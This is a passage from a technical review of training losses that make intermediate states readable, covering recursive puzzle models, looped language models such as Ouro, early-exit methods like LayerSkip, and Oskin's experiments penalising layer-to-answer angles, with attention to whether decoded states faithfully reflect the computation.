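where x is the encoded puzzle. After two such cycles, an output layer reads an answer from zH, and the loss compares it with the solution. The two states then become the starting point for another round, up to 16 in all. *Random Recursive Models* (2026), which uses the same scheme in a different architecture, writes the handover as

first state of round j = stopgrad(last state of round j − 1)

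where stopgrad passes the numbers on but blocks the gradient. Each round therefore learns to improve the answer from wherever it starts, and no round learns to prepare the state for the next.

That is as short-sighted as the local training of Wang and colleagues, but here it raises accuracy. An analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, found that supervising several rounds instead of one raised HRM's accuracy from 19% to 39%. Replacing an ordinary single pass with the two-state recursion inside each round helped much less, raising accuracy from 35.7% to 39.0%. *Random Recursive Models* also calls deep supervision a likely main driver of performance on ARC-AGI-1 and hard Sudokus. The early losses may do so little damage because HRM, unlike the image classifiers, adds the puzzle x again at every low-level update, so a later round can recover what an earlier one dropped.

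The foundation's figures come from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which simplifies HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). A single two-layer network updates a working state z six times from the input x, the answer state y and z itself, then updates y from y and z. TRM solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. The recursion matters more in this design. TRM's accuracy fell to 56.5% when the gradient covered only the last updates of a round, as in HRM.

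TRM keeps its readable answer and its working memory in separate states. In a Sudoku example, only the answer state decodes to the solution. Merging the two states reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to the merged state having to store both the current solution and the reasoning.

Whether the readable state is also the one the model uses to solve the puzzle seems to depend on the type of puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, intervened on HRM's two states, zH and zL. In Sudoku, preventing updates to zH after the first round lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing zL barely changed it. Copying zH from another puzzle pushed the output towards that puzzle's numbers. In Sudoku, therefore, the state that the output layer reads is the one that carries the solution from round to round.

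In mazes the roles were different. Copying zL from another maze at the fifth round or later reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Copying zH had little effect until the final round, when it lowered the share by 26 points. The intermediate path seems to be stored in zL, with zH mattering most when the model produces its output. Probing did not reveal this difference, since probes predicted whether the path was valid with over 90% accuracy from either state. The training loss was computed from zH in both tasks.

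Rodrigues and Kang also deleted individual probe directions from the states, and this did no more damage than deleting random directions. This result is weaker evidence than the swaps, because the same information may also lie along other directions.

### Looped language models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, brought supervised passes to language models. Their Ouro models send every token through the same stack of layers four times, with 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. The same unembedding produces a next-token prediction after each loop. At each position in the text, the loss is

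loss = sum over loops t of p(t)·ℓ(t) − β·H(p)

where ℓ(t) is the cross-entropy of the prediction after loop t. The weight p(t) is the probability that a small learned component, the exit gate, assigns to stopping there. The weights λ of the general objective are thus learned, and they vary from token to token. H(p) is the entropy of these probabilities, which is larger when they are more spread out. Without it, the later loops, which usually predict better, would attract more weight, receive more training and improve further, until only the last loop counted.

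Each loop produces usable predictions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the larger model scored 51.6% after one loop, 67.6% after two, 73.6% after three and 74.6% after four. Running it for eight loops lowered the score to 72.2%. This 2.6-billion-parameter model matched ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformers on most benchmarks, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training with a loss on each loop from the effect of looping itself.

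### The causal-path argument

Zhu and colleagues argue that this design makes the model's hidden reasoning faithful. A written chain of thought may justify an answer the model has already reached, whereas Ouro has to produce its answer through the sequence of states from the first loop to the last. Because the loss trains each state to be decodable, Zhu and colleagues call the text decoded from it "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents".

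Ouro receives the prompt only once, so later loops depend entirely on the states that earlier loops produced. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, showed that changing these states can redirect the computation. They lightly fine-tuned Ouro to track a letter as it passes from person to person, with up to four transfers. They then froze the model and trained a linear map to adjust the state before loops 2, 3 and 4. On questions with eight transfers, the model answered 251 of 256 correctly with the map and none without it.

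But the map could change any part of the state, including parts that the unembedding doesn't read. A state's position on the causal path does not show that its decoded text describes what it contributes. In the parallel-copy network, the hidden state is also the only route from input to output, yet its readable part does not produce the answer. A loss on every loop also leaves the unread parts of the state unconstrained, and Wu and colleagues note that it can leave even the state's overall scale uncontrolled.

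Zhu and colleagues define faithfulness by a counterfactual test, in which altering an intermediate state should alter the answer accordingly. They say they could not manipulate the hidden process, so they observed whether the decoded answers changed between loops. They used 1,000 pairs from Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, in which many cases are ambiguous. The smaller Ouro's answers after loop 2 matched those after loop 3 for 55.1% of the pairs, and those after loop 4 for only 36.1%. Linear probes on the state at the end of one loop could not reliably predict the next loop's answer. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that reasons in writing, a probe predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly before the written reasoning had any effect.

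These results are good evidence that Ouro had not fixed its answer by loop 2. They don't show that the answer decoded there influenced the final one. The same disagreement could occur if the readable part of the state held a provisional guess that later loops didn't use. Agreement of 36.1% is also odd, since two coin flips agree half the time. If every answer was a yes or a no, the model's general leaning towards one of them probably changed between loops, which could happen without re-evaluating each pair.

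Changes of this size are also unusual in ordinary generation. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) tracked the top prediction for each token through the loops on mathematics, arithmetic, safety and question-answering prompts. In the Ouro models and two others, 76% to 89% of the answer tokens already had their final top prediction after the first loop.

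Wang and Reid (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, where they intervened on the larger Ouro. They first found that its states are readable at the ends of the loops, where the loss trained them to be. There, the logit lens's top token matched the model's eventual output at 64% to 71% of positions, compared with 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop.

Wang and Reid could also read the middle layers, using a Jacobian lens fitted to the end of each loop. When they gave the model a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in loop 1. "Italy" appeared in loop 2 and remained in loops 3 and 4. The middle states of loops 2 and 3 both contained the concept, but it disappeared when they used a linear map to project the first state onto the second. The model therefore does not simply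 carry the vector for "Italy" forward. They conclude that each loop ends by converting its results into a word-like state, which the next loop encodes again.

This gives the causal-path argument some support, because it suggests that the loops pass information through the states that the loss made readable. However, although edits along the directions for particular words changed Ouro's answers in the expected way, Wang and Reid had to maintain them through all the remaining loops. If they stopped earlier, the next loop tended to rebuild the original content. That content may have survived in directions that the edit missed, or the model may have recomputed it from the states at other positions in the prompt. In either case, "Italy" in loop 2 can correctly identify a concept that the model uses, even if the final answer does not depend on that copy of it.

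## Training language models for early exit

A looped model can save compute by stopping after fewer loops, and an ordinary transformer can do so by stopping after fewer layers. But ordinary training leaves few layers to skip. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's first Llama 7B while it completed a short Python function. A token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a Python loop needed all 32 layers. The word "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost its place between layers 22 and 26, and then returned.

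LayerSkip trains the model to reach its final prediction at an earlier layer. It combines a loss on the predictions from intermediate layers with layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random during training.

### One head for every layer

Write hₗ for the hidden state after layer l, L for the number of layers, and fₗ for what layer l adds to the residual stream. For each training text, a random switch m turns the layer on or off:

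hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + m·fₗ(hₗ₋₁), where m is 0 with probability p(l) and 1 otherwise

The probability of skipping a layer rises with depth, from zero at the first layer to a chosen maximum, p_max, at the last:

p(l) = p_max · (2^((l−1)/(L−1)) − 1)

When training starts from random weights, an extra factor also raises these probabilities from zero over the course of the run.

The model then applies its final normalisation and unembedding, together called the language-model head, to the state after every layer. This is the logit lens, now used as a training objective. Each layer's prediction has a cross-entropy CEₗ, and the loss is their weighted average:

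loss = sum of w(l)·CEₗ / sum of w(l)

w(l) = s·l(l−1)/2 for every layer before the last

w(L) = (L−1) + s·(L−1)(L−2)/2

The constant s, between 0 and 1, controls how much the earlier layers count. For a four-layer model with p_max = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the values that Elhoushi and colleagues chose for Llama2 7B, the formulas give:

| Layer | Chance of skipping | w(l) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
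| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.6 | 13.6% |
| 4 | 10% | 3.6 | 81.8% |

If the four predictions had cross-entropies of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the loss would be (0.8 + 1.8 + 7.2) / 4.4, or about 2.23. With s = 1, the shares would be 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%.

The last layer dominates here only because the model is shallow. In a 32-layer model with s = 0.2, the same formula gives the last layer 11% of the weight if every exit's loss is included. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying all the exit losses at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. They rotated the losses instead, with each exit of Llama2 7B contributing once every eight steps.

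Layer dropout also makes states decodable without an exit loss. Whenever training skips the last layer, the output head receives the previous layer's state, so the ordinary output loss trains that state to give the right token.

### The cost at full depth

Elhoushi and colleagues continued training existing Llama models with this method and compared them with the originals. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer.

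| Model and test | Full depth, original | Full depth, LayerSkip | Middle layer, original | Middle layer, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B, MMLU | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama2 7B, TriviaQA | 58.5 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama2 13B, MMLU | 55.2 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| Llama2 13B, TriviaQA | 66.2 | 66.3 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama3 8B, MMLU | 66.5 | 60.5 | 27.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama3 8B, TriviaQA | 65.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 14.8 |

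The exits improved in every row, but stopping halfway still ruined most written answers. Full-depth performance dropped slightly for Llama2 and more for Llama3, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 54.2% to 45.0%. These differences reflect both the method and the extra training text, which the original models did not receive. Elhoushi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Llama, with and without LayerSkip, to convert requests into a formal notation. At full depth, LayerSkip lowered the share of exact answers from 85.9% to 82.9%. Stopping at layer 12 of 24 gave 79.4%, while the model trained without LayerSkip produced no correct answers when it stopped early.

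Training for early exit probably degraded Llama3 more because its middle layers started out further from the format the output head can decode. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among. On Wikipedia text, the middle layer's perplexity was 1,900 in the original Llama2 7B and 110,000 in Llama3 8B. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on increasing amounts of text, the last layer's perplexity fell, but the middle layer's rose sharply unless they added the exit loss. Llama3 had been trained on about four times as much text as Llama2, which may explain its higher middle-layer perplexity.

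### Choosing when to stop

A fixed exit layer gives easy and hard tokens the same amount of computation. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) instead compute a confidence score after each layer and stop once it reaches a threshold. Their most effective score was the gap between the two highest token probabilities. If "jazz" has a probability of 0.85 and "horn" 0.05, the gap is 0.80, which is enough for a threshold of 0.75. The threshold can be lower later in the text, because a mistake near the end affects fewer later tokens. To choose the threshold, they start from a strict value and lower it in steps as long as a statistical test on sample prompts confirms, with 95% confidence, that the average loss of quality stays within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, a Google T5 model with eight decoder layers used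 an average of 1.73 of them per token when summarising news, and ran about 3.5 times as fast.

LayerSkip can also check the early layers' predictions with the remaining layers, a method called self-speculative decoding. The first few layers draft several tokens. The remaining layers then process all the drafted positions together, and the model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first mismatch with its full-depth predictions. On news summaries, Llama2 7B drafted twelve tokens at a time from layer 8 and kept 68.9% of them. The summaries scored 0.078 for overlap with human ones, compared with 0.079 for the ordinary model and 0.012 for layer 8 alone. The model wrote them 1.86 times as fast.

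### Exit errors and training costs

An early-exit model can score lower because its training made the full network worse, because stopping early adds errors, or both. Reports that give only the score with exits switched on don't separate the two effects.

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, share one classifier across all layers, as LayerSkip does, and call the method aligned training. Their loss weights increase linearly with depth, so the layers of a four-layer model get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Sharing the classifier saves memory, since separate classifiers for GPT-2's twelve layers would increase the model from 117 million parameters to 542 million. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with ordinary training reached 80.28% accuracy. With early exit, the aligned model reached 77.96% and ran 1.36 times as fast, while a model with separate classifiers reached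 78.32% and ran 1.42 times as fast. The aligned model's 2.3-point drop in accuracy includes the effects of both alignment and early exit.

Fine-tuning gave more encouraging results. On several sentence-classification tasks, BERT fine-tuned with aligned training did better at every layer, including the last, than BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-2's next-token predictions improved at the intermediate layers, but this does not show whether its final-layer predictions got worse.

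Kapadia, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, do separate the two losses. Their 12-layer model writes no text. It turns a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, that search engines can compare with others. They train it to imitate a larger model and add an exit loss, whose main ingredient is

sum over layers of v(l)·σ(10·(0.98 − cos(eₗ, target)))

Here eₗ is the embedding computed from layer l, v(l) is a layer weight, cos is the cosine similarity, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. One version of the term uses the larger model's final embedding as the target, and another uses the small model's own. In the second version, a stopped gradient keeps the final embedding from moving towards the early ones. At inference, the model stops when the embeddings from two successive layers have a similarity of at least 0.95.

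On a test of sentence similarity, the ordinary version scored 0.777 and never met the stopping rule before the last layer. LEAP scored 0.760 with exits, stopped by layer 7 on 91.9% of sentences, and ran 1.61 times as fast. Five document-search tasks give a more informative comparison. At full depth, LEAP's average score was 3.3% higher than the ordinary model's, though both were low (0.107 and 0.104). Switching on the exits cut LEAP's score by 13.8% on average and by 24.7% on finding counterarguments. Nearly all the damage therefore came from stopping early rather than from training with the exit loss.

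A model with only seven layers is a simpler alternative to early exits, and it scored 0.792 on sentence similarity, higher than LEAP with exits. LEAP can still send a difficult sentence through more layers, but its training takes about 20% longer.

An exit loss can also fail to make the intermediate layers readable. In *BitSkip*, Bhuvaneswaran and Liu (2025) added an exit loss to an 85-million-parameter model with weights restricted to three values. Full-depth perplexity rose from 229 to 252. In a version with a further change to the numerical format, it rose from 185 to 216, and the second-to-last layer's prediction had a perplexity of 12,418. They attribute this to conflicting gradients in the shared head. Their weighting may also have contributed, because it favours early layers. In a four-layer model, it would give the first layer 48% of the exit loss and the last layer 12%, nearly the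 reverse of LayerSkip's order. They also used a small text collection, so the failure may not carry over to larger models.

### Less to skip in newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how much existing models could skip without retraining. Their stopping rule had an unfair advantage because it could compare each layer's scores with the final scores, which a model that exits early doesn't compute. They then looked for the largest saving that kept accuracy within five points of the full model's.

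| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is an exception to the downward trend. The figures are upper limits only for this rule, which requires the scores to resemble the final ones. A model can choose the right token while its other scores still look quite different. Even so, the results fit the high perplexity of Llama3's middle layers. They suggest that models increasingly need training to produce readable intermediate predictions, and LayerSkip's results suggest that adding them afterwards has become harder.

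### Training without an exit loss

Many language models change their hidden state only slightly in the middle layers and then turn it sharply in the last one. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measure the turn at layer l by

displacement = (1 − cos(hₗ₋₁, hₗ)) / 2

and add a weighted sum of the displacements to the ordinary loss. In their main setting, the last layer carries about 63% of the penalty and each earlier layer about 37% as much as the next. They penalise all layers because a penalty on the last alone moved the jump to the second-to-last.

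In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, the average angle by which the last layer turned the state fell from about 32 degrees to about 5, while most earlier layers turned it more than before. Full-depth performance improved slightly. The average over nine tests rose from 47.5% to 48.5% for a 170-million-parameter model, from 55.8% to 56.2% for a 1-billion-parameter model, and from 60.2% to 60.8% for the largest. The largest model's improvement persisted after instruction fine-tuning, when a GPT-4 judge gave the model an average score of 4.67, compared with 4.28 for the ordinary version.

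Shibata and colleagues did not measure exit accuracy. A state that barely turns in the last layer should decode similarly one layer earlier, but the penalty applies to angles rather than predicted words, and it is little evidence of how well a layer halfway through the model would decode. Conversely, they found that a Llama model still had a pronounced jump in the last layer after LayerSkip had trained its middle layers to predict the next token.

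Layer dropout alone gives much stronger exits. In Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, the probability of skipping a layer rises with depth but falls to zero by the end of training:

p(l, t) = p_max · (l−1)/(L−1) · (1 − t/T)

where t is the training step and T the last step. The falling schedule matters. Among 906-million-parameter models that each saved 20% of the training compute, the loss was 1.6% above the ordinary model's with a falling schedule and 7.0% above it with a rising one. LayerSkip had used a rising schedule when training from scratch.

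All losses are cross-entropies computed with natural logarithms, so a loss of 3.834 corresponds to a perplexity of about 46, and a loss of 2.143 to about 8.5.

| Parameters | Compute saved in training | Full depth, ordinary | Full depth, dropout | Exit at three quarters, ordinary | Exit at three quarters, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 15% | 1.849 | 1.836 | 3.943 | 2.329 |
| 3.9 billion | 20% | 1.732 | 1.745 | 3.834 | 2.143 |
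| 8.2 billion | 25% | not trained | 1.663 | not trained | 1.777 |

The early exit improved greatly in both models that have an ordinary baseline, while full-depth loss fell by 0.7% in one and rose by 0.8% in the other. The 8.2-billion-parameter model has the smallest gap between exit and full depth, but it has no such baseline, so how much capability it lost, if any, is unknown.

These models were trained on only 20 tokens of text per parameter. In smaller models trained on more per parameter, full-depth loss typically stayed within about 0.5% of the baseline, but the experiments did not measure whether the early exits still predicted well. This gap is important because LayerSkip found that middle layers become harder to decode as ordinary training continues.

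### Exits taken and exits not taken

If a model stops at layer 8 and outputs the token decoded there, the readout is faithful by construction because it is the model's output. Exit accuracy measures how good that output is. The guarantee covers only the token, since decoding "Paris" does not show how the first eight layers arrived at it.

The guarantee also does not cover the state's effect on later tokens. Attention in the deeper layers needs a state for every earlier position, including those where the model stopped early. Schuster and colleagues supply the missing states by copying the exit state to the deeper layers. This hardly affected the quality of their summaries, but it passes on the whole state, including any content that the decoded word does not express.

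When the model runs to full depth, the early prediction is no longer the output. The exit loss, like any readout loss, does not make the later layers use the information it has made decodable.

A shared head does make the early prediction easy to build on. Leaving out normalisation, the scores after one more layer are

U·hₗ₊₁ = U·hₗ + U·f(hₗ)

where f(hₗ) is what that layer adds. The early scores are a term in the later ones and reach the output unless something cancels them. With a separate head for each layer, even this default would be missing. But a default can be overridden, and the loss does not reveal when that happens.

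Suppose the early scores for "Paris" and "Rome" are 3 and 1. One possible later layer leaves them alone. Another works out its own scores, also 3 and 1, from parts of the state that the unembedding hardly reads, and adds whatever is needed to turn the early scores into these. On ordinary inputs, both layers add nothing to the scores. They differ only if a researcher swaps the two early scores by hand:

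| Later layer | Added normally | Final scores | Added after the swap | Final scores after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the early scores | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Replaces them | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | +2, −2 | 3, 1 |

Exit accuracy, full-depth accuracy and the agreement between them are the same in both cases. The second row is a simple version of what Wang and Reid may have seen in Ouro, where the next loop tended to rebuild content they had edited out.

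None of these papers swaps an early prediction for another and measures how the full-depth output changes. Jiang and colleagues come close to a claim about what the model uses when they call layers beyond a certain depth redundant because accuracy stops rising there. On CIFAR-10, it stopped rising after about seven of twelve layers. But the replacing layer in the example would also look redundant, and removing it would do no harm on ordinary inputs. The papers by Wei and colleagues and by Kapadia and colleagues measure similarity and the quality of exits taken. Bhuvaneswaran and Liu compare perplexities, and Shibata and colleagues compare angles and full-depth scores.

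Schuster and colleagues intervened on the text by replacing one generated token with the first layer's prediction. They then measured how much the rest of the output changed, which tests the consequences of exiting early.

In self-speculative decoding, drafted tokens can often match the final answer without influencing it. Llama2 kept more than two thirds of its drafted tokens, but only those that matched the full-depth prediction. If the model always picks its top token, replacing every draft with random tokens would slow generation but leave the final text unchanged.

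*Don't Drop Dropout* comes closest to testing the internal computation, with an experiment that removed every second layer from trained models. The ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 1.732 to 6.446, while the dropout model's rose only from 1.745 to 2.129. Later layers in the dropout model therefore depend less on any particular earlier layer. This helps save compute, but it may weaken the case for faithfulness, because a network that still works without a layer may also be able to produce its answer without the prediction decoded from that layer.

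## What happens when every layer must decode to the answer

Researchers who train models for early exit mostly measure speed and accuracy, which are little help in understanding how the added loss changes the computation. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied that change by training small transformers with a loss that pushed every layer, including the first, towards the model's final prediction. He then compared their internal computations with those of ordinary models.

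The models have the design of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 125 million parameters. Each trained on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. Their quality was measured by perplexity and by two tests, LAMBADA and BLiMP. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, which usually requires the wider context. BLiMP tests whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

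Training was unstable even without any added loss. Of nine ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, four failed. The other five were usable, with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.65. The averages below cover only usable models.

### Where an ordinary model does its work

At every layer, attention and the MLP each add a vector to the residual stream. Oskin decoded each of these additions with the logit lens and measured the angle between the resulting scores (a) and the model's final scores (b):

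cos(angle) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

At 0°, the addition favours the same tokens as the final prediction, in the same proportions. At 90°, the two sets of scores are unrelated, and at 180°, the addition lowers the scores of the tokens that the final prediction favours.

In the ordinary models, attention's additions were between 75° and 96° from the final scores at every layer. The MLPs' additions were at about 85° through most of the network, then moved closer to the final prediction over the last four layers, reaching about 55°. When Oskin decoded the running states, the model's eventual choice ranked first and stayed there from an average depth of 9.2 layers. For 39% of positions, this happened only in the final layer.

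The later layers also seem to add the answer as new content rather than produce it by rotating the earlier states. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change. The states became 1.74 times as long, and a rotation cannot change length. The last few MLPs contributed nearly all of the answer's score.

The angles show that most intermediate work does not directly favour the final answer. Oskin draws the stronger conclusion that the model does this work in directions that the unembedding discards, but an addition at 90° to the final scores can still change the scores of individual tokens. Suppose three tokens have final scores of 2, −1 and −1. An addition that decodes to 0, 1 and −1 is at exactly 90° to those scores, but it still raises the second token's score and lowers the third's. In the real models, too, the parts of the additions unrelated to the answer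 promote various other tokens and largely cancel by the end.

### Why attention might avoid the readout

Each layer's attention has twelve parallel units, called heads. At each position, a head computes a weighted average of vectors, called values, from that position and earlier ones. Oskin proposes that if the values carried predictions, this averaging would blur them.

In "Miles Davis plays the", for example, the model might predict "Davis" after "Miles" and "the" after "plays". If the values carried these predictions, attention at the last position would mix "Davis" and "the" into the scores there, where the model should be predicting an instrument. According to the insulation account, values at right angles to the readout can bring in the information that the sentence is about a jazz musician without disturbing those scores.

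To test it, Oskin took the five usable ordinary models and rotated every head's values slightly towards the readout, without retraining. A 10° rotation raised the next-token loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size (38 to 82 times across the models). A 20° rotation raised it 84 times as much. At 40° the ratio fell to 16, because a random rotation that large also raises the loss substantially.

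A control experiment repeated the rotations without the averaging, so each position kept its own rotated value. The ratio dropped to 1.05 at 10° and 1.14 at 20°. Turning the values towards the readout was therefore especially harmful only when attention then mixed them, as the insulation account predicts.

The control has a weakness, though. The model depends on the averaging, so removing it could ruin the predictions by itself. A further rotation in any direction may then make little difference, and the ratio would be close to 1 whether or not blurring was the cause. The 40° result shows how heavy background damage can shrink the ratio.

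The experiment also disturbs models after training. It shows that these models depend on where their values lie, but a model trained with its values elsewhere might have adapted. Oskin acknowledges that the insulation account is an inference from the measurement.

From layer 1 to layer 7, the MLPs' additions average 84.5° from the final scores, almost the same as attention's 84.9°. This is puzzling because MLPs don't mix information across positions, so there is no blur to avoid. The proposed explanation is that MLPs read and write in the space that attention uses, so their additions also point away from the readout. That is plausible, but the rotation experiment doesn't test it.

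### Two penalties

Oskin used two different auxiliary losses to push the layers towards the answer, and they gave very different results. One compares probability distributions:

KL penalty = (α/L) · sum over layers of KL(final prediction ‖ logit lens(hₗ))

L is the number of layers and α sets the strength of the penalty. The program averages the penalty over a sample of positions and stops the gradient through the final prediction, so that the final prediction isn't pulled towards the early ones. The tuned lens minimises a similar divergence, but it fits a translator to a frozen model, whereas here the model itself is trained to suit the logit lens. The penalty weights all layers equally, unlike LayerSkip.

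As α rose from 0.1 to 10, the angle between the mid-network states and the final scores fell from 75° in the ordinary model to 45°, 24°, 18° and finally 15°. It seemed to level off near 13°. Quality also fell, with LAMBADA accuracy dropping from 0.271 to 0.142 and perplexity rising from 19 to 28. In a follow-up, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) adds that the only strength that did not reduce quality left the layers' format almost unchanged. He also tried to keep the format constant by inserting a trainable rotation after every layer, but perplexity rose roughly tenfold and the format drifted more than before.

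The other penalty compares only the directions of the scores:

angle penalty = (α/L) · sum over layers of (cos(angleₗ) − cos θₗ)²

Here angleₗ is the angle between the scores decoded at layer l and the final scores, after subtracting each set's average, and θₗ is the target angle. Oskin set θₗ to 0° at every layer to push each one towards the answer.

The angle penalty ignores how confident a layer is. If the final scores are 2, −1 and −1, the first token has a probability of 91%. A middle layer with scores of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 gives it 40%. The angle between the two sets of scores is zero, so the penalty is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.82 bits.

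With α = 3, the angle penalty also brought the mid-network states to about 13°, with little apparent loss of quality. The usable models averaged 0.258 on LAMBADA with a perplexity of 19.5, compared with 0.266 and 19.2 for the ordinary models. The KL penalty at the same α gave 0.191 and 22.0. But only eight of the fifteen seeds with the angle penalty finished training, and only six of those (40% of all runs) were usable, so the near-baseline averages describe only those six.

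The KL penalty's gradient cannot change the final prediction, but the angle penalty's gradient reaches both the layer's scores and the final scores, as Oskin explains in the follow-up. The model can therefore lower the angle penalty by moving its final answer towards what the early layers can already produce. It is unknown how much of the difference in quality comes from this and how much comes from the angle penalty ignoring confidence.

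### An answer left over from cancellation

The last hidden state is the sum of everything the layers add, so the answer's score splits into one contribution per addition. If the final normalisation acts as a fixed rescaling, each contribution is the addition multiplied by the answer's row of the unembedding. In the ordinary models, the MLPs contributed +255 in total and attention almost nothing.

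In the six usable models with the angle penalty, the MLPs contributed an average of +9103 and attention −8113, leaving 990, which the final normalisation brings back to a workable scale. Attention's contribution was negative in all six models and cancelled about 90% of the MLPs' contribution. The angles are consistent with these totals: the MLPs' additions lay about 14° from the final scores, and attention's about 150°. The cancellation network in the earlier three-network example is based on this result, although the opposing terms there were a readable and an unreadable number instead of the MLPs' and attention's contributions.

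Oskin interprets the cancellation as a correction for blurring. In this account, when every layer must decode to the answer, attention mixes predictions from different positions and has to write in the direction opposite the answer to undo the blurring.

The penalty itself may be another reason for such large contributions. Suppose a layer has to hold other information, which adds a component of size 1 to its scores at right angles to the answer. An angle of 13° then requires an answer component of about 4.3. The model can meet the target by enlarging the answer component instead of removing the other information. This could explain why the MLPs write so much, though not why attention opposes them.

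These totals also break down what happened in a normal run, but they don't predict what would happen if a contribution were missing, because later layers would receive different states and respond differently. In the follow-up, Oskin measured this effect in an ordinary model, using single MLP neurons and single attention channels as components. When he removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a token's score, the score fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components made up the difference.

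Cancellation by itself is also normal. In the same ordinary model, individual components' contributions against the predicted token typically add up to twenty times the net contribution. The median across eighteen models in the follow-up was seven times. The angle-penalised models are unusual in that attention as a whole opposes the MLPs as a whole.

The totals of +9103 and −8113 could include constants that play no role in choosing a token, because they don't separate constants from contributions that vary with the text. In one ordinary model, Oskin found four attention channels in an early layer that wrote almost the same large values at every position. These values dominated the sums so much that one or two components seemed to account for 90% of a prediction. After each component's average was subtracted, it took 94 components to reach 90%.

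The later MLPs' large contributions show that they do much more than pass an early answer along, but not whether they build on the readable answer or replace it. Oskin did not swap the answer decoded at a middle layer for another and check the output, so this remains unknown.

### Effective dimensions

A hidden state of 768 numbers doesn't necessarily vary in 768 independent ways. The participation ratio, PR, estimates how many directions the states really use:

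PR = (sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the states' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the states along directions chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If four directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the PR is 16/4 = 4. If the four variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the PR is 144/84, or about 1.7.

In the first seven layers, the PR averaged about 25 in the ordinary models and 14 in the models with the angle penalty, with single runs of the latter ranging from 9 to 21. Perplexity and the LAMBADA and BLiMP scores stayed within the range of the ordinary models, so a study that measured only quality would have missed the change. Oskin recommends reporting the PR alongside any speed-up from early exit. He leaves open whether the narrower states would matter in a larger model or on a task that needs the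 missing directions.

These models may not have lost any content. In the second example above, all four directions are still in use, and the PR is low only because one of them varies more than the others. The angle penalty greatly increased the layers' output along the answer direction, so the same effect may account for part of the fall from 25 to 14. The PR also depends on how the states are normalised. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) lists values of about 10 and about 14 for states from the same Llama model under different normalisations.

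A very low PR does go with failure, and it can make a broken model look easy to read. In the follow-up, Oskin scored how well a neuron's weights identify the eight tokens that activate it most. Five usable ordinary models scored between 34% and 38%, while three failed ones scored between 41% and 49%. In two of the failures, one early layer had collapsed to about one or two effective dimensions, which left little variety in the states and so less to predict.

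### Requesting two phases

If ordinary models keep their early computation orthogonal to the readout and write the answer in late layers, a penalty can be used to train that pattern directly. Oskin kept the angle penalty but set the target to 90° for the first six layers and 0° for the last six. Training diverged for six of the eight seeds.

The two models that finished training met the target angles equally well, but one scored 0.237 on LAMBADA and the other 0.161. In the lower-scoring model, the participation ratio (PR) stayed near 2 through the first four layers. That model had met the 90° target by leaving most of its dimensions nearly unused, which the penalty does not prevent.

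Oskin then inserted a fixed rotation R between the two halves, which replaces h with R h:

R = Qᵀ R₉₀ Q

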